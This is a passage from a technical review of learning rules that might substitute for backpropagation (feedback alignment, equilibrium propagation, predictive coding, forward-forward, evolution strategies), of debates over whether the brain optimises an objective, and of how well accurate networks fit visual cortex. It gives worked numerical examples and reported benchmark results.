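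Ikemoto objects that the weight mirror and the Kolen–Pollack method need an extra process outside normal computing and learning, which makes them less biologically plausible. His own networks need noise to work, because each unit fires only when its input falls between two random numbers, and he uses the same noise to estimate the weights. With up to four hidden layers, these networks came within two percentage points of backpropagation on a subset of MNIST, a much easier benchmark than ImageNet.

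### Networks that settle

Another family of methods descends from the Boltzmann machine of 1985, whose learning rule compares two phases. In one, the experimenter holds the outputs at the right answer, and in the other the network runs freely:

Δwᵢⱼ = η (⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ held − ⟨sᵢsⱼ⟩ free)

The angle brackets mean an average over time. The learning rule is Hebb's rule with the outputs held at the right answer, minus Hebb's rule with the network running freely. When the network behaves the same way in both phases, the two terms cancel and the weights stop changing. Contrastive Hebbian learning later replaced the slow averages over random states with a single settled state for each phase.

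Equilibrium propagation, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio published in 2017, nudges the outputs slightly towards the answer instead of holding them there. If β is the strength of the nudge, the rule is

Δwᵢⱼ = (η/β) (sᵢsⱼ nudged − sᵢsⱼ free)

Suppose the output unit of the chain acts back on the hidden unit through the same weight, and both weights are 0.5. With an input of 1 and a target of 1, the hidden unit settles at 0.667 and the output at 0.333. A nudge of β = 0.01 moves them to 0.671 and 0.342. The product across the first connection rises from 0.6667 to 0.6711, and the product across the second from 0.2222 to 0.2296. Dividing each rise by 0.01 gives 0.44 and 0.73. The exact rates at which the loss falls as these weights rise are 0.44 and 0.74. Scellier and Bengio proved that the two calculations become equal as the nudge shrinks to zero.

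The connections that compute the answer also carry the effect of the nudge, so the network needs no separate backward path. Kendall (2026), in *Equilibrium Propagation and Hamiltonian Inference in the Diffusive Fitzhugh-Nagumo Model*, traces this to a symmetry in which any two units affect each other equally. Real synapses mostly work in one direction, so a brain would need some way to produce this symmetry. It would also have to compare two settled states for every example.

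Kendall extended the method to FitzHugh–Nagumo units, among the simplest neuron models that can produce spikes. These units break the symmetry because a slow recovery variable opposes the voltage. He proved that the symmetry reappears among the voltages once the network reaches a steady state, and trained a deep network of these units to 2.8% error on MNIST. The proof does not cover a network that is still firing spikes.

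Predictive coding began as a theory of the visual cortex, in which each area predicts the activity of the area below and only the errors travel up. In 2017 James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz adapted it to train networks, with predictions running from input to output and the output fixed at the correct answer.

In the original chain, the input predicts a hidden activity of 0.5, and a hidden activity of x predicts an output of 0.8x. The error is x − 0.5 at the hidden unit and 1 − 0.8x at the output. The hidden unit changes its activity until the sum of the squared errors is as small as possible, which happens at about x = 0.79. The errors are then 0.29 and 0.37. Each weight changes by the step size times the activity at its start times the error at its end, and the loss falls to about 0.076. The hidden error is 0.8 times the output error, the same ratio as in backpropagation, because at the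 minimum the effects of a small change in x on the two squared errors cancel.

For the output error to influence the hidden unit correctly, the output's error cell needs a connection back to that unit with the same strength as the forward connection, w₂. A local rule can keep the two strengths equal without weight transport, because both connections join the same two cells and change according to the same product of activity and error.

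The main drawback of predictive coding is that it is slow, because the network has to go back and forth many times for each example. Al Mubasher and Awad estimate that the version that reproduces backpropagation's gradients takes about 100 times as long as backpropagation. Beren Millidge, who worked on that version, told Quanta Magazine that an animal facing a leaping tiger cannot wait for a hundred iterations, but that a few may give a useful answer.

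### The forward-forward algorithm

In 2022 Hinton proposed an algorithm that sends nothing backward between layers. The network makes one forward pass with real data and one with fake data. For labelled pictures, the real version has the correct label written into its first few pixels, and the fake version has a wrong one. Each layer calculates its goodness g, the sum of its squared activities, and learns to make it high for real data and low for fake data. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forward-Forward Learning for Regression*, give each layer's loss as

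L = log(1 + e^(θ − g⁺)) + log(1 + e^(g⁻ − θ))

where g⁺ is the goodness for the real picture, g⁻ the goodness for the fake one and θ a threshold. With θ = 2, a layer with g⁺ = 3 and g⁻ = 1 has a loss of 0.63. If the two values swap, the loss is 2.63.

Each layer follows the gradient of its own loss, which requires only signals within that layer. For rectifier units, the change to a weight is the product of the activities of the two units it connects, scaled by the layer's error. This follows Hebb's rule for real data and reverses it for fake data. Each layer also rescales its activity to a fixed length before passing it on, because otherwise the next layer could simply use the previous layer's goodness and would have nothing left to learn. To label a new picture, the network tries every possible label and picks the one with the highest total goodness. This takes ten passes for digits and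 would take a thousand for ImageNet.

The original forward-forward algorithm scored about 59% on CIFAR-10. Later versions did much better. In *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling*, Chen (2026) built one of the strongest to find out how far the approach could go. It scored 91.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.7% for a matched network trained by backpropagation. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the scores were 67.3% and 73.2%. On ImageNet-100, a set of full-sized photographs in a hundred classes, Chen's network scored only 49.4%. A larger network trained by backpropagation had scored 75.6%, even though it learned its features without labels. Because the two networks differ in design, the learning rule accounts for only part of that gap.

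CIFAR-100 also groups its classes into twenty broader ones. On the same pictures, Chen's network trailed backpropagation by 8.0 points with the broad labels and 11.4 points with the fine ones, though he stopped this comparison well before training finished. On artificial tasks, where another network generated the labels, the forward-forward network narrowed its gap with backpropagation as the number of classes grew. Chen concludes that artificial tests make the method look more promising than it is.

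Advocates of the forward-forward algorithm often point out that it doesn't have to store every layer's activity. But on a laptop graphics processor with 8 gigabytes of memory, Chen's version used 7.9 gigabytes and processed 138 images per second. With each batch of images split in two, a standard way to save memory, backpropagation used 4.2 gigabytes and processed 157 images per second. Liu and colleagues report a much better result for networks that predict quantities instead of labels. Their forward-forward networks used 8% of backpropagation's memory at 32 layers and averaged 98.5% of its accuracy, but the tests covered only six small benchmarks.

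Wu, Liu and Chen (2026) offer two explanations in *The Price of Locality* for why the algorithm falls behind in deeper networks. First, all the layers learn at once, so each layer's inputs keep changing as the layers below it change. They prove that training then converges only to within some margin of each layer's best loss, but not that the margin is unavoidable. Second, activity patterns for different pictures become more alike from layer to layer, which leaves the deep layers few differences to learn from. Backpropagation avoids this second problem because each picture's own error reaches every layer.

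### Rules with no error signal

Some rules use no target, no error and no fake data. Hebb's rule is the oldest. Spike-timing-dependent plasticity refines it with the order of events, as biologists observed in living cells. If the sending cell fires up to about 20 milliseconds before the receiving cell, the synapse strengthens. If it fires just after, the synapse weakens. A common formula is

Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sender fires first, and Δw = −B e^(−Δt/τ) if it fires second

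where Δt is the gap between the spikes and τ is often around 20 milliseconds. If A is 0.01, a sender that fires 10 milliseconds early adds about 0.006 to the weight.

These rules use only quantities present at the synapse, so none of Crick's objections applies. But they use no information about the task, so they find only patterns that occur often in the input. In 2015 Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used this approach to train a spiking network of 6,400 excitatory cells on handwritten digits. The cells inhibited one another so that they specialised in different shapes, and the network labelled 95% of new digits correctly. SoftHebb, in which units compete and learn by a version of Hebb's rule, reached 80.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a final layer trained on labels.

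Adding a third signal makes such rules more capable. Each synapse keeps a fading trace of recent activity at its two ends, and a later signal, such as a reward, turns the trace into a lasting change. E-prop, published in 2020, gives every neuron its own learning signal from the output. It trained recurrent spiking networks to recognise speech sounds and play two Atari games, though not as well as backpropagation. It does not run backward through the network's history, which is the part of backpropagation that is hardest to imagine in a brain.

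### Which methods scale

Al Mubasher and Awad's survey of August 2026 collects the strongest result for each family. The table lists their accuracies, and its last row uses the survey's account of Diehl and Cook's network.

| Method | What reaches earlier layers | Strongest result in the survey | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | error, through fixed random weights | ImageNet, about a quarter of backpropagation's accuracy | – |
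| Weight mirror | error, through learned weights | ImageNet, 76.6% | 77.1% |
| Target propagation | a target | no useful ImageNet result | – |
| Equilibrium propagation | the effect of a nudge | CIFAR-10, 88.3% | about 0.6 points higher |
| Predictive coding | prediction errors | Tiny ImageNet, about 15 layers | slightly higher |
| Forward-forward | nothing | ImageNet, 26.21% | 76.21% |
| Spike timing | nothing | MNIST, 95% | over 99% |

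The forward-forward score is out of date. Chen lists 51.58% accuracy on ImageNet for a newer version of the method in a wider network, and another group has reported 73% on ImageNet-100. Forward-forward networks still perform far worse than networks trained with backpropagation.

Al Mubasher and Awad conclude that the learning rules that scale all send an error back through the network, as backpropagation does, and that strictly local rules do not scale. They define a strictly local rule as one that passes no error signal through the network, whether exact, random or learned. They would revise this conclusion if a strictly local rule matched backpropagation on the full ImageNet dataset or in a GPT-style language model, using comparable computing power for training. No result published by December 2026 meets this condition.

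Performance seems to depend on how accurately the error signal reflects each unit's effect on the final score. Feedback alignment sends back an error signal but performs badly, while the weight mirror sends one through weights that match the forward weights and performs nearly as well as backpropagation. Equilibrium propagation and predictive coding also send information back, but nobody has shown that they work on full ImageNet, probably because the networks take so long to settle.

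Decades of tuning backpropagation on hardware that suits it may explain part of the pattern. This tuning explains less about the weight mirror, which shares most of that machinery. The weight mirror requires training an extra set of weights and can at best match backpropagation, so engineers have little incentive to switch.

### Results from autumn 2026

Several papers from autumn 2026 study methods between a full backward pass and none. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, argue that fixed feedback fails because the layers above a unit respond differently to different images, while a fixed feedback weight is the same for every image. They gave each layer a small helper network that learns to predict the label from that layer's activity. The helper network's gradients then replace those of the real layers above.

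On ImageNet, a 32-layer ResNet scored 69.2% with backpropagation, 44.2% with direct feedback alignment and 61.3% with the helpers. A small vision transformer scored 73.6%, 0.7% and 66.3%. Lin and colleagues divided each network into three blocks and still used backpropagation within each block. On CIFAR-100, dividing the ResNet into sixteen blocks instead of four lowered the helpers' score from 55.4% to 50.5%, while backpropagation scored 68.0%. Lin and colleagues also trained recurrent networks on a decision task and compared them with recordings from prefrontal cortex. Among networks that had learned the task well, those trained with helpers resembled the recordings more closely than those trained by backpropagation.

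*LocalProp* (2026) trains networks in even more local stages. With a 50-layer ResNet, it reached 55.75% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.13% for backpropagation. With a transformer, the gap was about 40 percentage points.

In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) found conditions in which local training beats backpropagation. They trained one layer at a time, froze it, and trained the next on its output. Each layer learned without labels to respond similarly to altered copies of the same picture. In narrow four-layer networks this did worse than backpropagation through all the layers, but the gap closed as they widened the layers. At 32 times the starting width, the layer-by-layer network peaked at 78.3% on CIFAR-10 in one run, while the backpropagation network peaked at 77.4% and then fell to 75.4%. Part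 of the layer-by-layer network's advantage therefore comes from the backpropagation network getting worse late in training. In eight-layer networks, the local method nearly caught up with backpropagation.

Mansur and Zylberberg point out that brains are also wide and shallow compared with most artificial networks, and suggest that this shape may suit local learning. The idea is attractive, but results from four layers and ten classes are limited evidence for it. Engineers normally prefer to add depth, and local rules do worst in deep networks.

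Researchers have also started to automate the search for new learning rules. *A method to automatically discover symbolic local learning rules* (2026) describes a program that generates products of the quantities available in a layer, such as the weights and the activities on either side of them. Training then determines how much each product counts. Hebb's rule is one of the simplest formulas this method can produce.

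### Evolution strategies for language models

Evolution strategies also manage without a backward pass. A computer makes many copies of a network, adds different random noise to the weights of each, and scores every copy. The weights then move towards the noise that went with high scores:

w ← w + α (1/N) Σₙ rₙ εₙ

N is the number of copies, εₙ is the noise added to copy n (before scaling by a small number σ), rₙ is that copy's score compared with the others, and α is the step size.

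Four copies of the original chain cover every combination of shifting its two weights up or down by σ = 0.1. Each copy's score is minus its loss.

| w₁ | w₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1058 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1682 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.2048 |
| 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.2592 |

Copies with a higher w₁ do better, as do copies with a higher w₂. Multiplying each score by its noise, averaging, and dividing by σ gives 0.475 for w₁ and 0.292 for w₂. Backpropagation's values, with the sign reversed, were 0.48 and 0.30. For a network with a billion weights, no computer could try every combination, so the estimate is much noisier.

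For this reason most researchers believed that the method could not work on large models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used it for the final stage of training language models, adjusting all of their billions of weights. Reinforcement learning, the usual method for this stage, rewards good answers and uses backpropagation to change the weights. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) describes Qiu and colleagues' results as competitive with reinforcement learning in many areas, including mathematical reasoning.

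These language models had already learned nearly everything they knew through backpropagation. Fine-tuning them probably takes only small changes, and many different changes may work, so a noisy estimate is good enough. Training from scratch is harder, and *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) reports that training this way requires very many copies. Fine-tuning with evolution strategies therefore does not meet the condition that Al Mubasher and Awad set.

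Evolution strategies are also an unlikely model of how a brain learns. Like the reward rule that Mazzoni and colleagues used in 1991, they need only one number for the whole network, along with the noise added to each weight. But a brain cannot run many altered copies of itself on the same problem, so it would have to try the alterations one after another and would learn very slowly.

### What neuromorphic chips might change

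Local rules have had to compete with backpropagation on graphics processors, which compute the exact gradient efficiently. Neuromorphic chips keep each synapse's memory beside the circuit that uses it, which suits updates that depend only on nearby signals better than a backward sweep through all the layers. Intel's Loihi and the European BrainScaleS-2 can already change their synapses on the chip, but only by local rules. Engineers therefore usually train large spiking networks on graphics processors with surrogate gradients and move the finished weights to the chip.

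The Loihi chip did more than a thousand times better than conventional methods on a combined measure of energy and time for one kind of optimisation problem, but training a deep network is a different kind of task.

Equilibrium propagation may benefit from special hardware. An ordinary computer has to simulate the network's settling step by step, but some physical systems settle on their own. Kendall lists circuits of resistors, optical networks and masses joined by springs among the systems in which the method works in principle. A resistor conducts equally well in both directions, so a resistor circuit automatically has the symmetry that looks implausible in a brain. Direct feedback alignment suits optical hardware because scattering can multiply an error by a fixed random matrix in a single step. Ikemoto's noisy networks need only simple digital parts, though he doesn't claim that they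 would save time or power.

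## 2016–2026: Does the brain have an objective function?

In most substitutes for backpropagation, as in backpropagation itself, an experimenter chooses a loss and the learning rule reduces it. Nobody chooses a loss for a brain. If learning in a brain reduces some quantity, either something in the brain calculates that quantity or it exists only in a scientist's description. There may also be no such quantity. Brains and trained networks would then differ in more than their parts and learning rules, and it would make less sense to explain a brain area by the task it is optimised for.

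### Computed, implied and missing objectives

A system has an explicit objective if it calculates a score and uses it to guide its own changes. In Widrow and Hoff's Adaline, this score was the error that the operator read off the meter. An implicit objective is a quantity that falls as the system changes, even though nothing in the system calculates it. Marblestone and colleagues give the example of certain forms of Hebb's rule, which make a unit respond to the direction in which its inputs vary most. This minimises the error in reconstructing the inputs from the unit's output, but no synapse calculates that error. Some systems have no objective, because no single quantity keeps falling as they change.

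Implicit objectives are easy to find, because a rule can reduce a loss without following the gradient exactly. For a small change in the weights,

change in L ≈ −|g| |Δw| cos ψ

where |g| is the length of the gradient, |Δw| is the size of the step, and ψ (psi) is the angle between the step and the direction of steepest descent. The loss falls whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. At 60 degrees the cosine is 0.5, so the loss falls half as much as it would for a step of the same size straight downhill. Beyond 90 degrees it rises.

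In the two-weight chain used earlier, the slopes were −0.48 and −0.30. A rule that changes only w₂ moves the weights at 58 degrees to steepest descent and gets about 53% of the possible reduction in loss. Feedback alignment with a feedback weight of 0.3 moves them at 27 degrees. With a feedback weight of −0.3 the angle is 89 degrees, so a tiny step would still lower the loss very slightly. The loss rose in the earlier example because the step was larger.

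Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov proved in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?* (2024) that any small update that lowers a loss is steepest descent under a suitable measure of distance between settings of the weights. For example, a rule that changes w₁ twice as much as in ordinary gradient descent follows the steepest path if distances along w₁ count for less. Mathematicians call this natural gradient descent. The result also covers rules that sometimes raise the loss, as long as it falls on average over some period. Showing that a brain performs gradient descent in this broad sense therefore adds little to the observation that the animal gets better at something.

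Marblestone and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2016. A researcher can construct a cost function after the fact from the path a system took, but it explains nothing unless the brain has machinery that generates that cost and delivers it to the synapses.

### A rule that follows no objective

Suppose two weights change in tiny steps by

(Δw₁, Δw₂) = η (−w₂, w₁)

Starting from (1, 0), the weights move through (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), return to (1, 0), and keep circling forever. If this rule always lowered some score that depended only on the weights, the score would be lower after a full circle. But the weights are back where they started, so the score must be the same. No such score can therefore exist, even if distance is measured differently.

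Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic (2025), in *Curl Descent*, argue that learning in brains may include some motion of this kind, because real synapses follow a variety of rules and the same local signals can strengthen one synapse and weaken another. Ninou and colleagues took a chain of two weights whose product should equal a target, say 1, and reversed the sign of the gradient-descent change to the second weight. The sum w₁² + w₂² then stays constant, so the weights move along a circle. If they start at (0.5, 0.5), their product never exceeds 0.25, and they keep circling without reaching the target. If they start at (0, 2), they move along a larger circle to about (0.52, 1.93), where the product is 1 and the loss is zero.

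A network can therefore learn with a partly rotational rule. Larger networks with linear units could still settle on a solution when some units had reversed rules, provided the hidden layer was wide enough compared with the input. Learning failed in every network when more than half of the output connections had reversed rules. In some networks with nonlinear units, the reversals even sped up learning, because temporary increases in the loss could move the weights away from places where gradient descent stalls. These results are theoretical, and nobody has measured such rotations in a living brain.

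Marblestone and colleagues described how one might test whether the brain has an objective function. An experimenter would track the strengths of many synapses as an animal learned, then work out how much of the change followed the gradient of some function and how much was rotational. In 2016 nobody could monitor enough synapses to do this. A more practical test is to disturb a trained circuit, for example through a brain–machine interface, and see whether it returns to the state that the supposed objective predicts.

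### Many objectives instead of one

Marblestone and colleagues proposed that the brain has many cost functions, which differ between areas and change as the animal grows up.

The first concerns what a young animal needs to learn. Hands are small but important for understanding what other people are doing, and a general objective, such as predicting the next sensation, gives a baby no particular reason to attend to them. In 2012 Shimon Ullman, Daniel Harari and Nimrod Dorfman showed in a computer model how a crude built-in cue could help. A simple detector picks out likely hands by finding things that set other things in motion. These examples train a second recogniser to identify hands by their appearance and their position on the body. The second recogniser can outperform the detector because these cues let it find hands that are not moving anything. The model then learns to judge where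 people are looking, on the assumption that faces tend to turn towards hands.

The second reason concerns evolution. Engineers who take on a new problem usually keep backpropagation and write a new loss. If the cortex similarly separates a general way of learning from the objectives it serves, natural selection could improve the learning method for every area at once and change one area's objective without changing the others, so both could improve more quickly. Marblestone and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, and left open whether an objective applies to the whole brain, one area or a single cell.

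Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has a related theory that divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, hippocampus, cerebellum and striatum, and a steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The hypothalamus is a small region at the base of the brain that regulates things like hunger and body temperature. In *Response to Blake Richards*, Byrnes estimates that well over 90% of the human brain's volume learns within a lifetime and that the genome more or less fixes the rest. He and Richards, who proposed the framework of objective, learning rule and architecture, agree that the cortex adjusts itself to minimise one or more losses. Byrnes stresses that the choice of loss decides what the cortex learns, much as the same game-playing program can learn to win or lose at chess depending on the reward.

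In his essay for Asterisk, Marblestone explains how the steering subsystem might train the rest of the brain. A signal for survival or reproduction would arrive too late to guide learning, so evolution produced intermediate rewards for food, warmth, play and company. But the circuits behind these rewards are nearly fixed, and they have no built-in way to identify the cortical cells that will come to represent a friend or a joke. To solve this, Byrnes proposes a set of learned circuits called Thought Assessors. Each takes input from the learning subsystem and learns to predict one particular signal from the steering subsystem.

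Laughter is one of Byrnes's most developed examples. He thinks that circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when there are mild signs of danger but the animal is basically safe, as when somebody tickles a baby. An assessor learns to predict laughter from the activity in the cortex that comes before it, strengthening the connections that help it predict. As the child's concepts grow more abstract, the assessor can respond to a joke or an awkward silence. Each assessor would have an explicit objective, since it learns from the difference between its prediction and the signal that follows.

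The evidence for this picture varies in strength. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain*, an atlas of gene activity published in 2023, reports a remarkably high diversity of cell types in the midbrain, hindbrain and hypothalamus. Marblestone argues that this fits the picture, because hardwired instincts need many specialised parts while a general learner needs few. But this is weak support, because these regions also control breathing, heartbeat, hormones and reflexes, and might well need many cell types even if they sent no teaching signals to the cortex.

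Fruit flies provide better evidence. They have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each projecting to its own compartment of the mushroom body, a centre for learning associations such as which smells predict food. These neurons train the connections in their compartments, so the fly's small brain evidently has several separate teaching signals. But it is very different from a mammal's cortex, and 20 is far fewer than the hundreds or thousands of assessors that Byrnes expects.

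Birdsong is probably the clearest case of an explicit objective in the brain. A young songbird memorises an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether the note it has just sung was closer to the memorised version or further from it. When the bird sings to a mate, the same circuits suppress this error signal, and the learned song doesn't change. So the brain compares a result with a stored target, but only during practice. This evidence covers only one skill, and it does not show how an error might reach the right synapses in a deep network. Marblestone himself calls Byrnes's theory "far from validated in its details".

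### Errors as changes over time

If the cortex does reduce a loss, it has to solve credit assignment. O'Reilly (2026), in *This is how the Neocortex Learns*, argues that the cortex approximates backpropagation and that only one current theory explains how. He sets three conditions for such a theory. The learning method must belong to a class known to scale to very hard tasks, and he thinks backpropagation is the only candidate. The method must run on circuits that the cortex is known to have. The theory must also explain the chemistry at the synapse.

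In O'Reilly's theory, the same cells represent a prediction and then the outcome. Connections between cortical areas run in both directions, so when the outcome changes the activity in one area, the change spreads to the others. Each neuron's activity during the outcome, minus its activity during the prediction, is approximately the error signal that backpropagation would have sent it, so no cell has to represent the error itself. Equilibrium propagation uses the same principle, comparing a free phase with a nudged one.

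O'Reilly proposes that prediction and outcome alternate in the pulvinar, part of a relay station deep in the brain called the thalamus. Many connections of ordinary strength from higher cortical areas produce the prediction in the pulvinar's cells. A few exceptionally strong connections come from lower areas, whose cells fire in bursts every 100 to 200 milliseconds, and each burst briefly imposes the outcome. The pulvinar sends its current activity back to the areas that made the prediction. The first visual area could thus train the second to predict the next visual input.

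The learning rule is that of contrastive Hebbian learning, applied to these two phases:

Δw = x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻

where x is the activity of the sending cell and y that of the receiving cell, with a plus for the outcome phase and a minus for the prediction phase. A synapse should strengthen if activity rises between the phases and weaken if it falls. If activity stays the same, nothing should change, however high it is. Under a simple Hebbian rule, by contrast, constant high activity should strengthen the synapse most.

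Jang, Flores and colleagues (2026) tested this on slices of mouse hippocampus in *Synaptic Plasticity as a Function of the Temporal Derivative*. They stimulated the fibres leading to a cell at 25 or 50 pulses per second (Hz) for 100 milliseconds, then at the same or the other rate for another 100, while injecting a smaller or larger current into the receiving cell to match. They did this ten times with 400-millisecond gaps, and measured the cell's response to a test pulse about half an hour later. The second column of the table gives the rule's result, counting 50 Hz as 1 and 25 Hz as 0.5. The last column gives the response relative to its size before the experiment, plus or minus one standard error.

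| Input rate | x⁺y⁺ − x⁻y⁻ | Cells | Response afterwards (before = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 Hz, then 50 Hz | +0.75 | 12 | 1.42 ± 0.15 |
| 50 Hz, then 25 Hz | −0.75 | 18 | 0.73 ± 0.10 |
| 25 Hz throughout | 0 | 12 | 1.12 ± 0.15 |
| 50 Hz throughout | 0 | 11 | 1.09 ± 0.08 |

The first two rows give the most convincing comparison. Both conditions delivered the same number of pulses, yet one strengthened the connection and the other weakened it, and the difference is nearly four times its standard error. A rule that depends only on the total amount of activity cannot explain this. The last row gives a weaker case against Hebb's rule. Steady stimulation at 50 Hz produced less strengthening than a rising rate did, but the difference is only about twice its standard error, and a modest strengthening could have gone undetected in 11 cells.

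Jang and colleagues suggest a chemical mechanism. Calcium entering the receiving cell activates two enzymes, one that promotes strengthening of the connection and one that promotes weakening. If the first responds quickly and the second slowly, the connection strengthens while activity rises, weakens while it falls, and stays the same when activity is steady. They predict this difference in speed, but it still needs testing.

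The experiment used hippocampal slices from mice 16 to 18 days old, although the theory mainly concerns the cortex. The receiving cells often fired less than intended, so the rates in the table describe the input better than the output. Jang and colleagues always changed the activity on both sides of the synapse together, so a rule that depended only on the change in the receiving cell could have given the same four results. The experimenters also set the rates themselves, with no prediction or outcome involved. The synapses had the sensitivity to change that O'Reilly's theory requires, but the experiment could not show that a living cortex uses it to carry errors.

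Weakening after so little stimulation is surprising. *Nonlinear slow-timescale mechanisms in synaptic plasticity* (2023) reports that weakening typically takes at least 30 seconds of stimulation in hippocampal slices, while Jang and colleagues' whole procedure lasted under six seconds. O'Reilly is also one of the experiment's authors, so it would be worth having another laboratory repeat it.

### Rival accounts of learning in the brain

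Predictive coding, in which some cells explicitly represent errors, is the best-known alternative. O'Reilly objects that recordings show no clear division between cortical cells that represent activity and those that represent errors, and that higher areas plainly represent what an animal sees as well as what it failed to predict.

Another rival, behavioural timescale plasticity, comes from experiments on living animals. A long-lasting voltage in a cell's dendrites strengthens inputs that arrive up to several seconds before or after it. One such event can make a hippocampal cell respond to a particular place. Quanta Magazine describes this as a possible way to learn from a single experience, which gradual weight changes do badly. According to The Transmitter's *Learning in living mice defies classic synaptic plasticity rule*, this form of plasticity also explains better than Hebb's rule how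 hippocampal connections shift as mice learn to navigate a virtual environment.

O'Reilly thinks the two kinds of learning coexist. The fast kind would adjust output cells to immediate needs, while slower, error-driven learning builds the representations those cells receive as input. This is plausible, since the hippocampal cells that Jang and colleagues studied are in the region where researchers have examined the fast kind most closely. Those cells would then have to follow both rules, and researchers don't yet know how the two interact.

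The 200-millisecond cycle is also open to question. *On Biologically Plausible Learning in Continuous Time* (2025) describes simulated networks without separate phases, in which a synapse learns correctly only if its input and the matching error overlap in time. With a constant input, learning weakens in proportion to the delay, so an error that arrives 40 milliseconds into a 100-millisecond stimulus has about 60% of its full effect. Learning was reliable across many layers only when the synapse's window for change was 10 to 100 times as long as the stimulus. That implies a window of a few seconds for typical cortical signals, which is closer to behavioural timescale plasticity than to the interval in O'Reilly's theory. The two models deliver errors differently, though, so this result does not refute O'Reilly's theory.

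A 2019 review, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, called it an open question how the brain could implement backpropagation. The question is still open, despite O'Reilly's title, and he himself concludes that more experiments are essential. The first condition may be the weakest part of his argument. Backpropagation is the only method that has trained very large artificial networks well, but those networks start from random weights. A brain does not have to learn as much if it starts with useful wiring.

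### Evolution as an outer optimiser

In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) argues that most animal behaviour comes from the genome, not from clever learning algorithms. Animals are born with highly structured brain connections, which let them learn quickly from few examples. But the genome is too small to specify each connection. The human genome has about 3 billion letters and can hold at most about 6 billion bits, while the human brain has over 100 trillion synapses. Storing even one bit per synapse would take more than 16,000 times the genome's capacity. Because of this limit, which Zador calls the genomic bottleneck, the genome must instead store compact rules for growing a brain.

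*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* describes evolution and learning as two nested loops. In the inner loop, learning changes an animal's synapses during its life. In the outer loop, evolution changes the genome that determines how those synapses start out. The genome's small size may be an advantage, because it favours simple circuits that development can reuse in many places and that adapt when the environment changes. In Marblestone and colleagues' proposal, evolution would also set the objectives that the inner loop optimises.

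Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, go further and treat evolution, brains and artificial networks as instances of one process, in which a system with very many adjustable parts adapts to very many examples without discovering the rules behind them. They use face recognition to show how much the result depends on the examples. One artificial network learned from 200 million photographs of 8 million people and recognised faces better than people do. A person knows only about 5,000 faces, and Hasson and colleagues predict that the same network would behave more like a person if it learned only that many. If so, some differences between networks and people come from their training data and would remain even if both had the same objective.

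It is less clear that evolution has an objective. Selection favours variants that leave more descendants, but nothing calculates that number in advance, and a variant's success can depend on which others are common. Among the side-blotched lizards of California, orange-throated males outcompete blue-throated ones, blue outcompetes yellow, and yellow outcompetes orange, so the most common colour changes in a cycle that repeats every few years. Like the two weights that circle for ever, the population keeps changing without improving on any fixed score. In other cases evolution reliably improves something, such as an eye's resolution, and it is reasonable to speak of an implicit objective.

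### Engineering without a fixed objective

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, then at the University of Central Florida, tried abandoning the fixed objective on purpose. In novelty search, which they introduced in 2008, a program breeds small neural networks by mutation and selection, as in other evolutionary methods, but selects them for behaving differently from earlier networks and not for doing well at a task. The score is

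novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₖ)/k

where the d's are the distances between a network's behaviour and the k most similar behaviours so far. In one experiment the networks steered simulated robots through a maze, and a robot's behaviour was simply the place where it stopped. If the three nearest earlier stopping places were 2, 3 and 4 units away, its novelty was 3. A later robot that stopped at the same spot would score less, because the spot would no longer be new. Selection always has a score to work with, but the score keeps changing, and no fixed measure of success guides the search.

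In the harder of two mazes, the ordinary method, which rewarded robots for ending close to the exit, succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while novelty search succeeded in 39. Some dead ends came near the exit, so rewarding closeness trapped the population in them. Novelty search moved on once it ran out of new places to stop there. The trap resembles a local minimum in gradient descent, and the escape resembles one in Ninou and colleagues' networks, where a rule that sometimes increases the loss can escape places where gradient descent slows down.

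Novelty search still relied on human judgement about the task. Lehman and Stanley defined a robot's behaviour as its final position, and they stopped a run when a robot reached the exit. If they had compared robots by how often their wheels turned, the search could have kept producing new wheel movements that drove robots into the same wall. When they opened part of the maze's outer wall, so that robots could wander into unlimited empty space, novelty search lost most of its advantage.

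## 2023–2026: Better task scores stop producing more brain-like networks

In 2014, networks that recognised objects better also predicted the visual cortex better, as expected if any network that recognises objects well ends up with activity like the cortex's. By 2019, Kubilius and colleagues could find no such relationship among networks above 70% accuracy on ImageNet. Engineers have since built far more accurate networks, which allow a harder test.

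### Fit to monkey cortex falls

*Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2023) compared 104 networks on three sets of recordings from the inferior temporal cortex (IT) hosted on the Brain-Score website. On all three, recent networks fit the neurons less well as they became more accurate.

Linsley and colleagues saw two possible reasons. The networks might have learned to use the wrong features of the images, or their architectures might have become too unlike a visual cortex. Most recordings give one firing rate for a whole image, so they don't show which feature caused it. Linsley and colleagues therefore used recordings by Michael Arcaro and colleagues, in which a monkey looked at the same picture many times, each time fixing its gaze on a different point of a grid. This put a different part of the picture in the region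 the neurons respond to. The average firing at each point gives a map of the parts that excite the neurons. One monkey saw 14 pictures from 256 points each, and another saw 14 different pictures from 49 points each.

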